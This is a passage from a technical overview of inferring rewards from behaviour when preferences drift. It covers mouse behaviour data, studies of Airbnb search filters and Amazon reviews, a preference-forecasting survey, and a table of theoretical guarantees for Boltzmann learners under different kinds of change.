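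In a second real dataset, mice wandered an empty arena, and Ke and colleagues inferred five rewards for moving between behaviors such as walking, sniffing and grooming. Rewards that favored pausing became more common later in the recordings, which fits earlier findings that mice slow down over time. Dopamine readings from the same animals partly check these results. Their correlations with the five rewards ranged from 0.04 to 0.48, so the readings clearly support only some of them.

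Evidence about people covers longer periods but is less informative about rewards. *SIFT* (2026), a paper on search filters at the rental company Airbnb, compares guests' behavior in two separate twelve-month periods, matched by season. The filters a guest preferred changed far more than the filters' conversion value, which measures how well a filter converts once a guest applies it. Even this value changed by 35.5% for the average filter (24.2% when heavily used filters count for more) and by 88.3% for the least stable one.

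If a rarely chosen option's share of choices rose by 35.5%, a Boltzmann learner with β = 1 would raise the option's inferred reward by about 0.30. That is close to the slow drift that the commuter's learner could tolerate and much smaller than the reversal. The comparison is loose because conversion also depends on what is for rent and at what price, and because the guests' choice of filters was less stable.

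*MEMOIR* (2026), which studies recommendations based on Amazon reviews, uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the mix of product categories a shopper engages with differs between neighboring periods. When the two periods are equally long, this divergence equals the gain from knowing the dates. *MEMOIR* combines it with changes in ratings and the share of new items, after rescaling each measure relative to the other shoppers. The combined score can therefore show which shoppers changed most, but not how far their wants moved.

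Asking people directly what they want avoids having to infer rewards from their choices. *HorizonBench* (2026) had participants rate the same 52 items in seven surveys and forecast their own later ratings. Such forecasts could show whether people foresee changes in what they want. However, 86.9% of the participants worked in data annotation or AI training, so they may not be typical. Ratings can also be biased.

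### Kinds of change and their guarantees

The guarantees below assume a Boltzmann learner that pools all its data. In the first three rows, the person plans as if her current wants were permanent and is Boltzmann-rational with the β that the learner assumes. The distances apply to a single state with three options.

| Kind of change | Result that covers it | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| All wants grow or fade in proportion | Skalse and Abate on optimal policies, with the rule about gaps | Correct optimal policies; with three options, the correct ranking of options and a distance below 0.5 |
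| The best actions stay the same in every state | Skalse and Abate on optimal policies | Correct optimal policies; with three options and a single best one, a distance below 0.87 |
| Small drift, in proportion to the strength of the wants | Skalse and Abate on ε-robustness, with the rule about gaps | Distance at most 0.1 if no gap differs from the target's by more than 0.24L |
| Any change with a known limit on the average divergence | Hong and colleagues, with convexity | Squared error at most 2/c times the average divergence |
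| A learning person whose estimates approach a final reward | Abdel Sadek and colleagues | The error from early choices fades as the record grows |
| Complete reversal | Triangle inequality | None below 0.5 for both the first and the latest reward |
| Unrestricted change, with the latest reward as the target | The construction that makes the learner infer the opposite reward | None below 1 |
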